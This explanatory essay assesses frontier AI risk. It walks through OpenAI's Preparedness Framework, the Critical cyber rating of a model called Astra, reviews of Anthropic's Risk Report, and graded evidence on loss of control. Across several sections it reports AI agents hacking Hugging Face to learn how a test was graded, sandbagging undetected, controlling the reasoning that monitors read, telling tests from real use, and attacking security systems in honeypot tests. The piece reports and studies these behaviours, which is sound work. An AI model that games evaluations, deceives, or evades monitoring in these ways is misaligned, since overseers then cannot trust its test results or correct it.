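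Developers shape a model's capabilities and propensities through training, while whoever runs the model decides most of its access and can change that much faster than training can change the other two. Internet access was standard in UK AISI's cyber tests when Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project, but according to Anthropic it no longer is.

Access also matters before a company releases a model, because an agent that the company uses internally may work close to the systems that train and monitor it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally.

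### A capability threshold from start to finish

Many developers publish a framework that links a model's capabilities to the actions the company must take. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a good example because the company has since had to apply its highest level. The procedure has six steps.

1. **Define the harm.** The framework covers only "severe harm", meaning death or grave injury for thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars.
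2. **Choose the capabilities to track.** OpenAI tracks a capability if there is a plausible route from it to severe harm, tests can measure it, and the harm was not already possible with older tools. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. Three areas qualify: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.
3. **Set thresholds.** Each area has a "High" and a "Critical" level, which describe what a model could do or help somebody do.
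4. **Test the model.** OpenAI does this during development and before release.
5. **Add safeguards.** The required safeguards depend on the level the model has reached.
6. **Decide.** An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject. A committee of the board oversees the decision.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that a model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while one with Critical capability could open new ones.

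| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems by itself, or invent and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal |
| Why it matters | Attacks of known kinds could multiply | A single attacker could break into military or industrial systems, or into OpenAI |
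| What OpenAI must do | Have safeguards ready before release | Have safeguards during development too, and halt development until it has specified them |

A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level without ever trying to hurt anyone, because a malicious user could supply the intention. OpenAI does include propensity in its definition of "sandbagging", which is the ability and propensity to perform differently in safety tests than in real use. Sandbagging is one of several areas that OpenAI studies but that don't yet meet its conditions for tracking.

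The conditions for tracking exclude many risks. Knight's loss was less than half of one per cent of $100 billion, so even a much larger accident of that kind would not qualify. A gradual loss of human influence might be excluded because it is neither immediate nor clearly irreversible. A danger that nobody can measure is also excluded, however severe it might be. These limits keep the work manageable, but a model below every threshold may still be unsafe.

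### How GPT-6 Astra came to be rated Critical

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It was the first model to do so, and OpenAI released it two days later.

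The rating is based on Astra's test results. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that this score may be too high. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled and used a different published one. OpenAI therefore built a second test from flaws first published after the model's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found two previously unknown flaws during the test.

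OpenAI's security experts also gave Astra a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, and let it work with up to 64 assistant agents. They supervised it but were not allowed to offer ideas. After 29 hours it had broken out of the browser's protections. The experts then realised that this version of the browser lacked some of the public version's defences, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra broke into the operating system within 12 hours.

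Irregular, an outside company, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra failed all seven "Elite" challenges in its FrontierCyber results. This is compatible with OpenAI's finding because the two companies used different targets and set-ups. A model with a 10% chance of solving each Elite challenge would fail all seven about 48% of the time, so Astra's failures are weak evidence of a firm limit.

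The threshold refers to "many" well-defended systems, but OpenAI has described its experts' results in detail for only two. OpenAI's rating was therefore partly a cautious judgement. UK AISI's later Zero Energy test, in which Astra broke into a well-protected simulated network, supports the rating.

The rating describes what Astra could do "with the right tools and access" (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). It does not predict what the released product will do, which depends on safeguards against malicious users and against unauthorised actions by the model itself. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyber attacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because about one request in 12 still got through, OpenAI also monitors use and restricts the most advanced cyber features to selected users.

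OpenAI's response was less drastic than the framework's word "halt" suggests. It had already paused some training for two weeks after hundreds of its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find out how a test was grading them (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*). It then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls and restarted a large training run on 28 August. OpenAI itself judged the new safeguards sufficient, and it published only a summary of the internal report behind that judgement. Even so, OpenAI delayed work on its most capable model because of the threshold, and applying the threshold did not require anyone to decide whether the model understood anything.

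### A reason for safety that expires

A company can also argue that its models are safe because they fall short of the danger level. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains an argument partly of this kind. To show that the risk from misaligned models is low, Anthropic claims that:

- its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do damage without anyone noticing;
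- it expects little harm from the misalignment it knows about, and thinks severe misalignment that it has missed is very unlikely to affect a model's behaviour generally;
- its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from most of the misalignment that remains.

These claims concern capability, propensity and the setting, in that order. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed them in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July 2026, but mainly because of its models' limited capabilities rather than its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Because of examples in the private version,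 they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues based this fairly brief review entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, so the company at least didn't soften the criticism much.

A simple calculation shows why it matters which claim is doing the work. Suppose that

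chance of catastrophe = a × t × f

where a is the chance that a model is able to carry out a disastrous plan, t is the chance that it tries if it is able, and f is the chance that the safeguards fail if it tries. The figures below are invented.

| | Present model | More capable model |
|---|---|---|
| Able to do it (a) | 1% | 60% |
| Tries, if able (t) | 10% | 10% |
| Safeguards fail (f) | 50% | 50% |
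| Chance of catastrophe | 0.05% | 3% |

The company's alignment training and safeguards are just as good in the second column, but the danger is 60 times as great. To get back to 0.05%, the company would have to divide t × f by 60. The danger could be even greater, because a more capable model may also be better at getting past safeguards, which would raise f.

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models' limitations had so far made it confident that they were safe to deploy. Less than 17 months later, it rated Astra Critical.

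How long such a reason holds depends on how fast models improve. Suppose a disastrous plan would require tasks eight times as long as models can manage, and the length they can manage doubles every six months. The reason will last 18 months, or nine if progress is twice as fast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Outsiders cannot easily check this estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

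On the same day, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low. But it thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. An early-warning threshold is meant to leave time for better safeguards, so it is useful only if the company notices when a model crosses it.

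### Three systems assessed

Assessors can ask the same questions about machines as different as a loitering munition like the V2U, a trading program like Knight's router, and a language-model agent like Astra with its safeguards off.

| System | Capability | Propensity | Access | Scale | Reversibility | Human-like understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-targeting munition | Finds and hits whatever fits a profile, sometimes wrongly | Attacks whenever something fits | An explosive, and the area it can reach | One strike each, but an army can launch thousands | Nobody can undo a death; the army can stop launching | Almost nobody claims it |
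| Trading program | Makes over a thousand trades a second | Trades whenever its code tells it to | The firm's money and a direct link to the market | One firm and the stocks it trades | The market recovers; the firm may not | Almost nobody claims it |
| Language-model agent | Breaks into networks and does many other tasks | Varies with the model, the instructions and the setting | Whatever its user, or a flaw in somebody's software, lets it reach | Many copies at once, across many organisations | Owners can rebuild a network but cannot take back stolen data | Serious disagreement |

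The hardest entry to fill in differs from row to row. An assessor who knows the munition's target profile can say when it will attack, but not who will be in the area. The trading program's behaviour is also predictable in principle, so it is most useful to know whether an automatic limit will cut it off. For the agent, propensity is the least certain entry, and access is almost as uncertain because the agent may gain more access by itself.

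Proof that Astra understands nothing would not change the forecast in its row. Astra would be just as likely to break into a network like Zero Energy, and the stolen data would be just as hard to recover. In the case of the munition, a machine that doesn't understand surrender is more likely to shoot someone who is surrendering, but the army could measure this in trials as a rate of mistaken attacks and include it under capability. Similarly, if consciousness made a machine kinder, as VanRullen thinks is conceivable, the kindness would be included under propensity.

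Evidence that a system understands could still help an assessor guess how it will cope with untested situations. Assessors can therefore use the last column to form hypotheses about the others, which is most useful where measurements are limited.

### What the tests miss

Risk assessments are thin in many places. Capability tests can overstate what a model can do, as when Astra recalled a published flaw, or understate it when the test is poorly set up. Bengio and colleagues call present capabilities "jagged" because systems that excel at difficult tasks still fail at some simpler ones. A score on one task therefore doesn't reliably predict performance on another. Bengio and colleagues also report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release.

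If a model can hide an ability by sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, a low score is weaker evidence that it lacks that ability. This matters for METR's conclusion that the risk was low, which depended on Anthropic's models lacking certain abilities. OpenAI reports that its model Astra could sandbag without detection when testers pushed it to. Astra was also better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning, which monitors rely on. In most of these tests, people told the model to evade monitoring, and OpenAI found Astra less likely overall to break security rules.

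Propensity is harder still to measure because it changes with the situation. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built "honeypot" tests, which tempt a model to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attempted such attacks in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. But Astra often attacked outsiders in UK AISI's simulated challenges, although it usually recognised that the responses were fabricated. Each of Astra's results describes its behaviour in one kind of situation, so neither is its "true" propensity.

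A model that behaves well in 100 independent tests could still behave badly up to about 3% of the time. At that rate, a million similar tasks would produce about 30,000 incidents. OpenAI revised Astra's system card a few days after release to stress that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has made a model behave better or has only taught it to do well on the companies' alignment tests. A model that had learned to recognise honeypots would get the same perfect score on them as one that would never attack.

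### How good is the evidence on loss of control?

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) grades 19 recent studies of eight properties that threat models associate with loss of control. It assesses whether each study measures the property it claims to measure, whether it covers the whole of that property, and whether the result would hold outside the laboratory.

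Three of the researchers rated each study separately and settled disagreements by majority vote. A study with a serious failing on any question counted as "speculative". A study that mostly raised cautions made the property "weakly" plausible or implausible, depending on what it found. Only a largely sound study could make the property "highly" plausible or implausible.

| Property | Rating | Evidence |
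|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible | Seven assessments, the most for any property |
| Reward hacking | Weakly plausible | Two studies that agree |
| Agency, persuasion, self-preservation | Weakly plausible | Few studies, narrow experiments, or both |
| Goal misgeneralisation (pursuing the wrong goal in new situations) | Weakly plausible | Also few or narrow |
| Autonomous replication (copying itself and keeping the copies running) | Speculative | Two studies that disagree |
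| Situational awareness | Weakly implausible | The soundest study found against it |

Overall, Uuk and colleagues judge loss of control "weakly plausible". This grade describes the evidence, not the probability: some evidence points towards the danger, but it has serious weaknesses, chiefly that no study reliably shows what would happen in real use. They doubt that this can ever be fully fixed for the most dangerous properties, because no responsible researcher would release a system to see whether it escapes control.

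At least one grade, the one for situational awareness, is probably too low for current models. The studies cover systems only up to mid-2025, and situational awareness now looks much more plausible than its grade implies, given how often Astra recognised fabricated responses. Even with the original data, more generous scoring could have raised the grade to weakly plausible. On the other hand, Uuk and colleagues suspect that their sample contains too many striking results, because studies that find nothing attract less attention.

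The Mythos 5 incident provides some of the real-world evidence that the 19 studies lack, since the model acted against a real developer on the real internet. It is good evidence of deception but poor evidence of a drive for lasting power. Uuk and colleagues also looked only at systems that actively seek power, so their grade doesn't apply to accidents like Knight's, or to people gradually handing decisions to machines until they can no longer take them back.

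### The gap between capability and control

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, another paper from October, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) work backwards from the worst outcomes. They argue that a catastrophe requires neither consciousness nor hostility, and that greater intelligence does not lead directly to extinction. A dangerous process would first have to affect the real world and spread widely. People would then have to fail to stop it, and afterwards fail to recover. Each step needs its own evidence. Astra's test results, for example, are relevant to whether an attack could begin, but hardly at all to whether society could recover.

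To connect these steps with the growth of AI, Sienicki and Sienicki define a capability–control gap:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI(t) stands for the consequential capabilities of AI systems at time t, and C_control(t) for the combined ability of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, monitor, constrain and interrupt what those systems do. If capability grows faster than control, the gap between them widens.

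Sienicki and Sienicki call this "conceptual shorthand", because neither quantity has an agreed measure and subtraction requires both to be in the same units. Even with common units, the answer can depend on the scale. In this invented example, hours measure both the longest task an agent can complete and the longest task whose results people can reliably check.

| | This year | Next year |
|---|---|---|
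| Agent can complete | 2 hours | 16 hours |
| People can check | 1 hour | 12 hours |
| Difference | 1 hour | 4 hours |
| Ratio | 2 | 1.33 |

The gap has quadrupled when measured as a difference but shrunk by a third when measured as a ratio. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a widening gap would not prove that control was inadequate, because the existing safeguards might be much stronger than necessary. A gap that stays the same might have been unsafe from the start.

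Comparing the damage an agent could do with people's ability to notice and reverse it is more useful for a single task. A hospital that lets an agent edit patients' records can measure how many records the agent could alter in an hour, how long staff take to notice a wrong change, and how many changes they can reverse in a day. If the agent could corrupt 5,000 records before anyone noticed, and staff could restore 200 a day, repairs would take 25 days. The hospital can then limit the agent to 50 changes an hour, or keep a copy of the records that the agent cannot access.
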